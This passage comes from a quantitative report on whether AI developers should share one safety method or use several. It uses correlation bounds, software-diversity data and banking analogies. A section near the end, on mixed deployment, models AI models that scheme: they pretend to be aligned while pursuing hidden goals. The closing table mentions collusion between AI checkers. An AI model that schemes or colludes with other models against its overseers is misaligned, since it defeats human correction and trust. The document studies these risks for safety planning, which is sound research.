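The direction can reverse. With equal failure probabilities of 0.10, a shared-cause standard must have a correlation above 0.33 to beat this mix, even though the mix's correlation is only 0.2. If the standard followed the highest-U pattern in the table and the mix the lowest, that threshold would rise to 0.61.

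The reversal disappears if both arrangements follow the beta-binomial model. The standard would then have a U of about 0.268, well below that of the other arrangement. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) gives a more general condition. When borrowers' chances of default all rise with one common risk factor, a stronger dependence on that factor makes the total loss more spread out around the same average (larger in *convex order*). For developers with the same p, a more spread-out number of failures means a greater chance of no failures, and so a lower U. Sharing a method therefore lowers U if it makes every developer's chance of failure depend more strongly on a common factor without changing p. A higher pairwise correlation isn't enough to show that U will fall.

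### Which pattern is more realistic

We have no data on catastrophic failures for choosing a pattern, but we have some on ordinary errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses a *Gaussian copula* to represent the mistakes of language models. Each model gets a hidden score, made up of a part common to all models and a part of its own, and makes a mistake when the score falls below a threshold. The paper reports that errors simulated this way behave much like real ones. For five developers at p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.2, a Gaussian copula gives a U of about 0.31 and a probability of about 0.004 that all five fail, close to the beta-binomial figures.

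*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) finds that the copula underestimates how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A Gaussian copula with one common factor predicted 2.1%, and giving each pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to some problems causing all the models to fail at once, much like the single draw in the shared-cause model.

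If developers' failures are like this, U is higher than a beta-binomial or copula model with the same pairwise correlation would predict. But the gap should be smaller for five developers than for 67, because Chen found no gap for pairs of models and a steady increase as the group grew. The estimate is also based on only 17 problems.

The pattern of shared failures can change even when the subject matter doesn't. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of the same questions in their own words, there were 10 that every model got wrong. A pattern measured on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and even weaker evidence about catastrophes.

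Anyone who takes a correlation from this literature should also check whether it is between hidden scores or between yes-or-no failures, because the correlation between hidden scores is higher. In Chen's mathematics data the two are 0.78 and 0.53, and in the five-developer example a ρ of 0.2 between failures corresponds to a hidden correlation of about 0.42. Chen reports that confusing the two in an earlier version of the analysis made the copula look wrong by a factor of 32 instead of about 2.5.

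Nuclear engineers don't consider only pairs of failures. Risk assessments for commercial plants mostly use the alpha-factor model or a relative of it, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The alpha-factor model has a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together, so it can distinguish a flaw that disables two pumps from one that disables four.

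### What holds for every pattern

A fully correlated standard is never worse than a mix if p_S is no higher than p_M. The standard's U equals p_S, and the mix's U is at least p_M however its failures are related, so this result doesn't depend on a model.

The result extends to a mix of good and bad methods, where U is at least the failure probability of the riskiest method. Suppose four developers use methods that fail with probability 0.05, a fifth uses one that fails with probability 0.20, and the failures are independent. U is then about 0.35. If all five switched to the *worst* of these methods and their failures became fully correlated, U would fall to 0.20. The example shows how much full correlation can lower U, but it does not justify the switch, because the expected number of failures would rise from 0.4 to 1.0.

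For a standard that is less than fully correlated, Li proves an upper limit that holds for any pattern. Add up the failure probabilities, then subtract the joint failure probabilities of n − 1 pairs that connect all the developers, as in a chain from the first to the last. When every developer has the same p and every pair the same ρ, this simplifies to

U ≤ p + (n − 1)(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

At ρ = 1, the second term is zero and U equals p, as before. At ρ = 0.9, U is at most 0.10 for five developers with p_S = 0.073. Such a standard is at least as good as any mix with p_M = 0.10, however the mix's failures are related.

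Knowing the mix's correlation allows a stronger comparison, because the Dawson–Sankoff bound then gives a lower limit on the mix's U. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) describes this bound as the best possible one based on the sum of the individual failure probabilities and the sum of the probabilities that each pair fails together. For five developers with p_M = 0.10 and ρ_M = 0.1, those sums are 0.50 and 0.19. U is lowest if no more than two developers ever fail together, in which case it is 0.50 − 0.19 = 0.31.

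The earlier example, in which standardization halved the failure probability to 0.05 and raised the correlation to 0.8, passes this test easily. U is at most 0.088 under the standard and at least 0.31 under the mix, so standardization gives the lower U whatever the two patterns are.

With the same two correlations, standardizing on a method worse than the mix is certain to give the lower U only if p_S is below about 0.19. The limit is 0.27 if both arrangements follow the shared-cause model. Between those two values, which arrangement has the lower U depends on how failures cluster in groups of three or more, which can't be determined from measurements of pairs.

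## Choosing between one method and several when their reliability is uncertain

We can work out how failures cluster if we know what makes them correlated. One cause is uncertainty about a failure rate that developers share. A new safety method might fail at 2% of the developers that use it or at 20%, and experts may be unable to tell which, but the rate is the same for every developer that adopts the method. This true failure rate is the *method reliability*, Θ (theta), so a low Θ is good.

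Suppose Θ is either 0.02 or 0.20, with even odds, and developers using the method fail independently at whichever rate is the true one. Each developer's failure probability p is then 0.11, the average of the two. Once Θ is fixed, two developers both fail with probability Θ², which averages (0.0004 + 0.04)/2 = 0.0202. Independent failures at p = 0.11 would give only 0.0121. The excess, 0.0081, is the *variance* of Θ, its average squared distance from its mean. Dividing by p(1 − p), as in the definition of ρ, gives

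ρ = Var(Θ) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.0081 / 0.0979 ≈ 0.083

HKUST's lecture notes on credit risk, *Mixture models for modeling default correction*, derive the same formula for loans. Frey and McNeil's *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (2003) shows that ρ can't be negative in a model like this and can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the distribution of Θ. ρ is 0 if we know Θ exactly, and 1 if the method either works everywhere or fails everywhere.

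Here, one developer's failure is evidence about the shared method but doesn't cause another developer to fail. If developer 1 fails, the odds that the method is the bad kind rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and developer 2's failure probability rises from 0.11 to 0.184. For someone who already knew Θ, the first failure would not change that probability, and the correlation would be zero. This part of ρ_S therefore measures our uncertainty about the method, and it shrinks as evidence comes in.

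A correlation of 0.083 is low, given that one possible failure rate is ten times the other. As the HKUST notes point out, only large variation in the failure rate produces much correlation. To match the earlier example of p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8, a standard method would need something like a 94% chance of being flawless and a 6% chance of failing at four out of five of its users.

Both models used so far are special cases of this one. In the beta-binomial model, Θ has a beta distribution. In the shared-cause model, Θ is 1 with probability ρp, 0 with probability ρ(1 − p), and p with probability 1 − ρ.

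Software engineers use the same mathematics, except that the unknown quantity is how hard a task is. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. All four programs handle the input that makes up 99% of use, so failures occur only in the other 1%. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs, written by teams that never talk to each other, fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times what it would be if their failures were independent. That is a correlation of 0.64, even though the teams share only the problem. Alignment problems that are hard for every method would raise ρ_M in the same way.

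### Four developers and two equally promising methods

Suppose methods A and B each have a failure rate of either 0.02 or 0.20, with equal probability, and the two rates are independent. Four developers have no reason to prefer either method, so the natural choice is to hedge, with two developers using each.

If all four share a method instead, U (the chance that at least one fails) is 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078 when the method is good and 1 − 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.590 when it is bad. There are four equally likely situations:

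| Situation | U if all four use A | U if they split two and two |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods good | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| A good, B bad | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| A bad, B good | 0.590 | 0.385 |
| Both methods bad | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.334 | 0.360 |

Hedging by splitting developers between the two methods makes things slightly worse, because whenever exactly one method is bad, some developers are certain to be using it. The split exposes only two developers to the bad method instead of four, but the first two account for most of the risk. At a failure rate of 0.20, U is 0.36 with two developers and 0.59 with four.

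Picking B, or tossing a coin between A and B, would also give 0.334. A three-one split gives 0.353, and four separate methods of this kind give 0.373. The expected number of failures is 0.44 in every case. The penalty for splitting grows with the number of developers. Ten developers have a U of 0.538 if they share a method and 0.621 if they split five and five.

The two reliabilities might not be independent, since both methods are probably more reliable if alignment is easy. If their correlation is 0.5, the split's U falls to 0.347. If it is 1, the methods are either both good or both bad, and the split does exactly as well as sharing. The split does worst, with a U of 0.385, if one method is good exactly when the other is bad.

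### Why no split beats the better standard

The example generalizes. The proof below was derived for this report and is not a published theorem. It assumes that each method has one failure rate for all its users and that failures are independent once those rates are known. The rates can have any distribution and can be correlated.

1. Let S_A be the chance that all n developers come through safely if they all use A. Then S_A = E[(1 − Θ_A)ⁿ], where E means the average over everything we are unsure about. Likewise, S_B = E[(1 − Θ_B)ⁿ].
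2. If k developers use A and the rest use B, the chance that everyone is safe is S_mix = E[(1 − Θ_A)ᵏ × (1 − Θ_B)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].
3. Write X for (1 − Θ_A)ⁿ, Y for (1 − Θ_B)ⁿ, and w for k/n, the share of developers using A. Then S_mix = E[Xʷ × Y¹⁻ʷ].
4. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives E[Xʷ × Y¹⁻ʷ] ≤ E[X]ʷ × E[Y]¹⁻ʷ. Hence S_mix ≤ S_Aʷ × S_B¹⁻ʷ.
5. The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of S_A and S_B, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Since U is 1 minus the chance that everyone is safe, the mix's U is at least as high as that of the better standard.

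Step 4 follows from the fact that a weighted geometric mean of non-negative numbers x and y never exceeds their weighted average: xʷy¹⁻ʷ ≤ wx + (1 − w)y. If x = X/E[X] and y = Y/E[Y], each averages 1, so the right-hand side averages 1 and the left-hand side averages at most 1. Multiplying both averages by E[X]ʷ × E[Y]¹⁻ʷ gives Hölder's inequality. If S_A or S_B is zero, S_mix is also zero, so the result holds without this argument. The same steps work for three or more methods.

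Developers don't need to know which method is better, either. If they draw lots and all use the winning method, with A's chance of winning equal to its share of the mix, w, then the chance that everyone is safe, averaged over the draw, is wS_A + (1 − w)S_B. This is at least as large as S_mix, though the draw may pick the worse method.

The closest published result is probably in *On optimal grouping and stochastic comparisons for heterogeneous items* (Hazra, Finkelstein and Cha, 2017). The paper shows that when components come from several stocks of different quality, a series system (one that needs every component) is most reliable if all its components come from one stock, while a parallel system is most reliable if they are drawn from the whole mixed population. It assumes that components are independent. *Optimal grouping of heterogeneous components in series–parallel and parallel–series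 systems* (Fang, Balakrishnan and Jin, 2020) allows dependence within a stock but not between stocks. The Hölder argument doesn't require stocks to be independent of each other.

The proof shows only that if a mix meets the assumptions, at least one of the mix's *own* methods would do as well or better if everyone used it. This is consistent with the last section's example, where a mix beat a better but more correlated standard, because that standard wasn't one of the methods in the mix.

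The proof also covers methods with different weaknesses. Suppose dangers X and Y each arise with probability 0.10 and never arise together. Method A fails for every developer using it when X arises, and method B fails for every developer using it when Y arises. If all developers use the same method, U is 0.10. If some use A and the rest use B, U is 0.20, because either danger now causes a failure at some developer. Methods that cover each other's weaknesses would be ideal as two safeguards on one system, but they are the worst combination for two developers that must both stay safe.

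### The best standard need not have the lowest failure probability

In the proof, the better standard is the one with the lower U, which isn't necessarily the one with the lower p. Suppose five developers can choose between a familiar method, which fails independently at each developer with probability 0.10, and an all-or-nothing method, which fails at all five with probability 0.15 and otherwise works at all five. The familiar method is safer for any one developer, but its U is 0.41, as before, compared with 0.15 for the all-or-nothing method.

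An industry that standardizes on the method with the lowest p can therefore do worse than one that uses a mix. If four of the five developers use the all-or-nothing method and one keeps the familiar method, U is about 0.24, compared with 0.41 if all five use the familiar method. If the fifth developer also switches, U falls to 0.15. But if only one developer switches to the all-or-nothing method, U rises from 0.41 to 0.44.

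The difference can be large even if the method isn't all-or-nothing. For example, a new method might have a failure rate of 0.01 with probability 0.75 and 0.45 with probability 0.25. Its average failure rate, p, is 0.12, a bit worse than the familiar method's 0.10, but U, the chance that at least one of five developers fails, is only 0.27. By this criterion, it is as good as a method known to fail at a rate of about 0.062.

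A high failure rate raises U only to a limited extent, because once one developer has failed, more failures don't count. As the industry grows, U depends more and more on the chance that the method is nearly flawless. With a very large number of developers, U approaches 1 minus the probability that Θ is exactly zero, and p no longer appears in the formula.

*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) finds the same effect for a single program that runs many times. It uses data from an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program to recognize incoming missiles in radar data. On average, a version failed about 7 times in 10,000 test cases. A program with that failure rate would be certain to fail eventually. But 6 of the 27 versions got through a million test cases without failing, and if those six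 have no faults, a randomly chosen version has only a 78% chance of ever failing. Using the average rate instead of the full range of rates always overestimates the chance of failure over many runs.

As a result, U favors the method we understand less when two methods have the same p. Choosing the all-or-nothing method raises the expected number of failures from 0.50 to 0.75, and the chance that all five developers fail from 1 in 100,000 to 0.15. Nobody should accept that trade unless they think one catastrophe is as bad as five.

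Dung and Mai recommend nearly the opposite for safeguards that protect one system. They argue that research should often favor a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if it is more failure-prone. A method with a higher p can be the better choice in a stack of safeguards if its failures are less correlated, and across developers if they are more correlated.

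### Methods that suit different developers

The proof does not hold if a method works better for some developers than for others. Suppose method A always works for developer 1 and always fails for developer 2, and method B does the reverse. If both developers use the same method, one of them fails. The only safe choice is for each to use the method that works for it, which gives a U of 0 instead of 1.

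The argument's first step is wrong because it treats (1 − Θ_A)ⁿ as the chance that everyone using A is safe, which is true only if they all have the same failure rate. But using two methods isn't enough to make the industry safe. If developer 1 uses B and developer 2 uses A, both fail.

The result is less stark if a method fails with probability 0.02 where it fits and 0.20 where it doesn't:

| Arrangement | U |
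|---|---|
| Each developer uses the method that suits it | 0.040 |
| Both use A, or both use B | 0.216 |
| Each uses the method that suits the other | 0.360 |

A split is better than a single standard here if it has at least a 45% chance of being the right way round. Choosing by coin toss gives a 50% chance, so even a random split is slightly better than a standard.

A coin toss isn't good enough in general. Let a₁ be the chance that developer 1 is safe with method A, b₁ the chance that it is safe with B, and a₂ and b₂ the same for developer 2. If the two developers share a method picked by a coin toss, both are safe with probability (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)/2. If they use different methods and a coin decides who gets which, both are safe with probability (a₁b₂ + b₁a₂)/2. The difference is

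(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) / 2

Whether two developers are safer sharing a method depends on the difference between the two methods' chances of working at one developer, multiplied by the same difference at the other. This product is positive when the same method is better for both developers, which makes sharing safer, and negative when each method is better for one of them. If the chances are uncertain, the choice depends on the product's average. So for people who can't tell which method suits which developer, it depends on whether a method that does well at one developer tends to do well at the other.

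A safety method that works for one developer will probably work for others most of the time, but there are reasons to expect exceptions. Dung and Mai note that RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability-based methods mostly fit the way models are built today, with most abilities acquired before alignment training starts. Debate assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. The industry's standard method could therefore work poorly for a developer that trains its models differently from everyone else.

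A method's reliability can also depend on its *safety tax*, Dung and Mai's term for what a developer gives up, often in performance, to make a system safe. A method with a high safety tax may work well at a rich company and badly at a struggling one that cuts corners on it. Littlewood and colleagues mention similar limits in ordinary software projects, where managers have to use the staff they have, and a method that did well in one setting may not do well in another.

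There is some experimental evidence that a method's effect depends on the model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) measured how several ways of fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular use) with little compute changed its safety. The effect varied with both the fine-tuning method and the base model. Gemma models became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, Qwen models had mixed results, and LLaMA models changed least. But only one of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, and the methods tested are for adapting a model, not for making it safe.

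*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers weaker evidence that developers may need different methods if their models misbehave in different ways. AI systems proposed fixes for several kinds of misbehavior, and one training method dominated the proposals for each kind, though not always the same one. In two cases, the proposals switched about halfway from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, to preference optimization, which trains it on comparisons between answers. However, these are counts of what the AI systems tried, and they don't measure which method works best for which developer.

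A developer usually knows more about its own models than an outside body does, so if developers choose their own safety methods, the resulting mix should suit them better than one assigned at random. How much better depends on how well people can identify the best method, and the evidence on that appears later in this report.

### Forced diversity in software

Popov and colleagues consider systems that run two versions of a program side by side. They ask whether the designer should force diversity by requiring the versions to come from different development processes, or let each team choose its own process. They find that forcing diversity is a robust choice when nobody knows which process is better, which seems to contradict the Hölder result.

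Let q_A be the chance that process A produces a faulty version, and q_B the chance for process B, which is the worse of the two. They assume pessimistically that two faulty versions always fail together. With forced diversity, both versions are faulty with probability q_A × q_B. If each team independently chooses A with probability α, the figure is (αq_A + (1 − α)q_B)². At α = 0.5 forced diversity is never worse. In general, free choice wins only if

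α > 1 / (1 + √(q_A/q_B))

If B is ten times as likely as A to produce a fault, forcing the teams to use different methods makes a faulty pair more likely only when they would otherwise choose A more than 76% of the time. Forcing diversity makes a faulty pair almost three times as likely if the teams would choose A 90% of the time, but about one-eighth as likely if they would choose B 90% of the time.

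All of this concerns systems that survive if one version works. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant with two protection channels, either of which can order a shutdown. The calculation is quite different if both versions have to work. Suppose one method has a failure rate of 0.02 and the other 0.20, nobody knows which is which, and two developers choose in one of three ways:

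| Arrangement | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| They share a method picked by a coin toss | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Each tosses its own coin | 0.208 | 0.012 |
| They must use different methods | 0.216 | 0.004 |

Forced diversity is the arrangement that makes it least likely that both developers fail, but most likely that at least one does. Both results follow from the fact that the product of two unequal numbers is smaller than the average of their squares. The chance that both developers fail is the product of their failure rates, and the chance that both are safe is the product of their chances of being safe, so using different methods lowers both.

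Software researchers' advice on how to allocate methods among versions also reverses when every version has to work. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider a system that needs only one working version. With five versions and three equally good methods, they find that allocating the methods as AABBC is better than AAABC. If all five versions have to work, the Hölder result favors using one method for all of them.

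Forcing diversity can still lower U if the alternative is that most developers choose badly. Popov and colleagues have data on 246 programs written to solve a mathematical puzzle, 217 of them in the language C and 29 in Pascal. In this sample, 45 of the C programs were faulty (21%) but only 3 of the Pascal programs (10%). Their counts allow a comparison of pairs:

| Pair of programs | At least one faulty | Both faulty |
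|---|---|---|
| Two C programs | 37% | 4.3% |
| Two programs in whatever languages people chose | 35% | 3.9% |
| One in each language (forced) | 29% | 2.1% |
| Two Pascal programs | 20% | 1.1% |

Forced diversity beats free choice in both columns, since most people chose C and forcing raises Pascal's share from 12% to half. But a pair of Pascal programs does better still, as the Hölder result implies it should. (With only three faulty Pascal programs, the lead is a thin one, and the people who chose Pascal may simply have been better programmers.)

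The "both faulty" column is a worst case, because two faulty programs can fail on different inputs, so that one works where the other fails. When the pairs ran, 2.3% failed with free choice and 1.6% with forced diversity. Popov and colleagues therefore see a dilemma for a designer who has strong evidence that one process is better. Two versions from the better process are less likely to be faulty, but versions from different processes may be less likely to fail on the same inputs. Under the any-failure criterion, developers with equally suitable methods don't face that dilemma, because coincident failures lower U. They would still have a reason to try both methods if they could find out which was better before the critical attempt.

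## What changes when catastrophe takes several failures

Splitting four developers between two equally promising methods made things slightly worse when one failure was enough for disaster. If disaster takes two failures, the split is better. The table uses the same four developers and the same two methods, each with a failure rate of either 0.02 or 0.20:

| Failures needed | All four share a method | Two use A, two use B |
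|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

Both arrangements have the same expected number of failures, but the split more often produces a single failure and less often produces several. When exactly one of the methods is bad, developers who share a method have an even chance of all using the bad one, while the split never has more than two of them using it. Hedging is therefore the better choice at every threshold here except the lowest.

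### Five developers and a better common method

Those two methods were equally good. The choice is harder when the common method is better, as in the earlier example of five developers with p_S = 0.05 under standardization and p_M = 0.10 and ρ_M = 0.1 under the mix. In the shared-cause model, where one draw sometimes settles the outcome for everyone, the chance of at least m failures is

ρp + (1 − ρ) × B

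where B is the chance that at least m of five *independent* developers fail. The last column of the table gives the value of ρ_S at which the two arrangements carry equal risk:

| Failures needed | Mix | Standard at ρ_S = 0.8 | Break-even ρ_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.085 | none |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.045 | none |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.20 |

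"None" means that the standard has the lower risk at any correlation. When catastrophe takes three or more failures, the standard is better only if its correlation is below the break-even value. With a worse standard and a threshold of one failure, the correlation instead had to be above the break-even value to make up for the standard's lower quality.

At ρ_S = 0.8, the mix becomes less risky than the standard once catastrophe takes three failures. The standard's risk hardly changes as the threshold rises from three to five, because when three developers fail under it, the other two nearly always fail as well. A common method twice as safe as those in the mix still carries more risk at a threshold of three. To match the mix, it would need to be four and a half times as safe, with a failure probability of about 0.022.

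In the row for two failures, more correlation raises the standard's risk, but to at most 0.05, still well below the mix's 0.083. Whether correlation raises or lowers the chance of reaching a threshold depends on how p, the probability that a shared draw causes a disaster, compares with B, the probability that separate draws cause one. With five developers and a threshold of two, B is smaller than p as long as p is below about 0.13, so correlation raises the risk. Above that, separate failures are common enough that two of them often coincide by chance, and correlation lowers the risk. For a threshold of three, the switch comes at p = 0.5.

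When all five must fail, the formula becomes ρp + (1 − ρ)p⁵. The second term is tiny unless failures are very common, which leaves a rule of thumb: standardize if

ρ_S × p_S < ρ_M × p_M

In the example, the common method scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the mix scores 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the mix is about four times safer by this criterion. A common method that halves the failure probability is less safe than the mix if it more than doubles the correlation.

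The rule works badly for two developers, because the chance that both fail independently is too large to ignore. With the same probabilities, it gives a break-even correlation of 0.20, but the true value is 0.35. It also works badly if the mix's failures are almost independent.

The choice of model affects the break-even values less than the risks themselves. If both arrangements follow the beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies smoothly between industries, the last three break-even values are 0.31, 0.20 and 0.16. But the chance that all five fail drops from 0.010 to 0.0006 under the mix, and only from 0.040 to 0.032 under the standard. The mix's advantage therefore grows from a factor of four to about 50.

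### Why research on monoculture counts total failures

Much of the worry about everyone using the same AI comes from lending and hiring, where it is natural to count the cases that every model gets wrong. If five banks screen applicants with similar models and one wrongly turns down a good borrower, the borrower can try another bank, but its model will probably make the same mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) therefore defines the failure of a monoculture as every model in a group misjudging the same case.

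The criterion fits because an honest borrower needs only one bank to judge the application correctly. The comparison reverses for fraud, because a fraudster needs only one bank to make a mistake. Five different models give the fraudster five separate chances, while five identical ones give only one. AI developers are more like the banks facing the fraudster if one failure is enough for disaster, and more like the banks facing the honest borrower if one safe developer is enough to prevent it.

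Cohen and colleagues ask whether a single data set can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail together. The benchmark is to train each model on its own independent data. If one model misjudges a case with probability 0.1, five such models all misjudge it with probability 0.1⁵. How close one data set can come to this depends on where the errors originate:

- Some errors come from random choices made during training. Training again with fresh random choices then helps, and for a certain class of learning procedures Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.
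- Other errors come from the data. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual records, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. Every model trained on that sample may then reject them, however many models there are. Getting that chance down to 1% takes about 4,600 records.

A safety method can fail because of bad luck in training or because it doesn't work against a particular danger. Five developers who apply the same method separately get some protection against bad luck, but five attempts are no better than one against a danger the method doesn't address.

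### Banks that fail together

With a fixed threshold of five failures, four count as harmless and five as a catastrophe. With a threshold of one, a single failure counts as just as bad as five. A *damage function* assigns an amount of harm to each possible number of failures, so the harm can increase more gradually. The aim is then to minimize the expected harm.

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) modeled bank failures in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. In their model, each bank divides its money among several risky assets and fails if its losses are larger than it can absorb. A single bank is safest when it spreads its money evenly across all the assets. But if every bank does that, they all hold the same portfolio and tend to fail at the same time. The even portfolio is therefore much like a shared safety method with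 a low failure probability and a high failure correlation.

In the model, k bank failures cost society kˢ. If s = 1, two failures are twice as bad as one, so only the expected number of failures matters, and every bank should hold the same, safest portfolio. As s grows, simultaneous failures cost more relative to single ones, and at some point it becomes better for banks to hold different portfolios, even though each bank is then more likely to fail.

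A smaller example, with two banks, two assets and invented numbers, shows the switch. Each asset has an 8% chance of a mild crash and a 2% chance of a severe one. A mild crash ruins a bank only if all its money is in that asset, while a severe crash also ruins a bank with half its money there. Two mild crashes together ruin a bank that holds both assets.

| | Each bank holds one asset | Both banks hold half of each |
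|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 0.100 | 0.046 |
| Chance that exactly one fails | 0.180 | 0 |
| Chance that both fail | 0.010 | 0.046 |

The expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01 × 2ˢ for the separate portfolios and 0.046 × 2ˢ for the identical ones. These are equal when 2ˢ = 5, or s ≈ 2.3. Identical portfolios are better unless both banks failing is more than five times as bad as one failing.

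Beale and colleagues find that the expected cost depends largely on how exposed the banks are to risk and how much their holdings differ. They suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another.

The any-failure criterion is the limit of the same damage function as s approaches 0, because kˢ then approaches 1 for any number of failures above zero. The case s = 2 is also convenient, since it has an exact answer that needs only p and ρ. The square k² equals k plus k(k − 1), and k(k − 1) is twice the number of pairs in which both developers fail. Averaging gives

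expected cost = np + n(n − 1)[p² + ρp(1 − p)]

The formula doesn't depend on how failures cluster in groups of three or more, so it holds for every such pattern. For the five developers, the expected loss is 0.5 + 20 × 0.019 = 0.88 with the mix and 0.30 + 0.95ρ_S with the standard. The two losses are equal at ρ_S ≈ 0.61. If the standard's correlation is 0.8, its expected loss is 1.06, so the mix is better.

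Other values of s require a model again. With the shared-cause model the results are:

| s | Harm of five failures compared with one | Break-even ρ_S |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | the same | none |
| 1 | 5 times | none |
| 2 | 25 times | 0.61 |
| 3 | 125 times | 0.32 |
| very large | unlimited | 0.20 |

At ρ_S = 0.8, the two arrangements have the same expected damage when s is about 1.8, which makes five failures around 17 times as bad as one. So a person who accepts the example's numbers and this kind of damage function can choose between the arrangements by deciding whether five simultaneous catastrophes would be more or less than 17 times as bad as one.

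With p fixed, correlation raises the expected harm if the damage function is *convex*, meaning that each further failure does more harm than the one before, and lowers it if the function is *concave*, meaning that each further failure does less. In the shared-cause model, a shared draw makes every developer fail together with probability p, so the expected harm is p times the harm of total failure. With separate draws, a convex function gives at most this much expected harm, because three failures out of five, for example, do at most three fifths of the harm of five. For a concave function, the inequality is reversed. A threshold function is flat, jumps, and is then flat again, so it is neither convex nor concave unless the threshold lies at one end of the range. This is why the effect of correlation on the chance of two or more failures depended on p.

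### Models that might be scheming

Nardo's *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025) applies the idea to AI models that may be *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals. A company that has several types of model and fully trusts none of them can run many copies of the type it trusts most, or a mix of types. Either all copies of a type are scheming or none are, so a mix makes it more likely that at least some of the copies are honest.

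Nardo works through a case with ten types, one more trusted than the other nine:

- With probability 0.2, every type is scheming.
- With probability 0.2, no type is scheming.
- With probability 0.6, the types differ. The trusted type schemes with probability 0.1, and each of the others, independently, with probability 0.2.

If a share x of the AI is scheming, the chance of catastrophe is x raised to the power η (eta). This exponent plays the same role as s for the banks, and Nardo sets it at 5. Running only the trusted type gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. In the best mixture, the trusted type does about 19% of the work, the others split the rest equally, and the risk is about 0.20.

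Almost all of that 0.20 comes from cases where every type is scheming, which no mixture can prevent. This mixture removes nearly all of the 0.06 that a mixture could remove. But it raises the expected share of scheming AI from 26% to 31%. It also raises the chance that at least one type in use is scheming from 26% to 73%, which makes it much worse by the any-failure criterion.

Setting η = 5 is a strong assumption, since it implies that when half the AI is scheming, the chance of catastrophe is only 3%. But the result also holds under the much weaker assumption of η = 2, where the same mixture has a risk of about 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the trusted type alone. At η = 1, where only the average share matters, the mixture's risk rises to 0.31 and the trusted type alone is better.

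A more general version of the model has a formula. Let q be the chance that the common training process produces schemers. Each model follows this shared outcome, except that with probability ε (epsilon) it turns out the other way. If ε is 0, all the models are alike, and a larger ε means more diversity. In a large population, the share of schemers is close to 1 − ε if the shared outcome is bad and close to ε if it is good, so the chance of catastrophe is

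c × [q(1 − ε)^η + (1 − q)ε^η]

where c is the chance of catastrophe when every model is scheming. With c = 1, q = 0.10 and η = 2, the best amount of diversity is ε = 0.10, and it lowers the risk only from 0.10 to 0.09. With η = 5 the best ε is about 0.37, and the risk falls to 0.016.

However, ε changes each model's own chance of scheming, q + ε(1 − 2q), as well as the correlation. With η = 2, raising ε from 0 to 0.10 lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.39 but raises each model's chance of scheming from 0.10 to 0.18. If diversity lowered the correlation to 0.39 but left each model's chance of scheming at 0.10, the risk would fall to 0.045, half the formula's figure. The formula therefore gives a rather pessimistic estimate of diversity's benefit when q is small, because the group is then probably honest and a model that differs from it is usually scheming.

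For large q the bias goes the other way. This affects the claim, made alongside the formula, that any diversity makes things worse if the damage function is concave (η below 1). The claim is true if q is at most one half, but not always if q is higher. With q = 0.8 and η = 0.5, for example, the risk is 0.80 with no diversity, rises to about 0.82 at ε = 0.06, falls back to 0.80 at ε ≈ 0.22, and reaches 0.71 at ε = 0.5. In general, complete randomness (ε = 0.5) gives a lower risk than no diversity whenever q is greater than 0.5^η.

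Diversity helps in the counterexample by making the average model safer, not by reducing correlation. When most models would be schemers, making them turn out at random lowers each model's chance of scheming, in this case from 0.8 to 0.5. If that chance is held fixed and the damage function is concave, lower correlation brings no gain.

### Layers on one system

The same distinction explains when to follow Dung and Mai's advice to favor techniques whose failures are less correlated, even if those techniques are more likely to fail. Their comparison of seven alignment methods covers the five failure modes that RLHF is vulnerable to, as well as a high safety tax and collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

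| Method | Failure modes out of seven |
|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 |
| RLAIF | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 6 |
| Debate | 5, with the safety tax unclear |
| Representation engineering | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | 2 |
| Scientist AI | 1, with two unclear |

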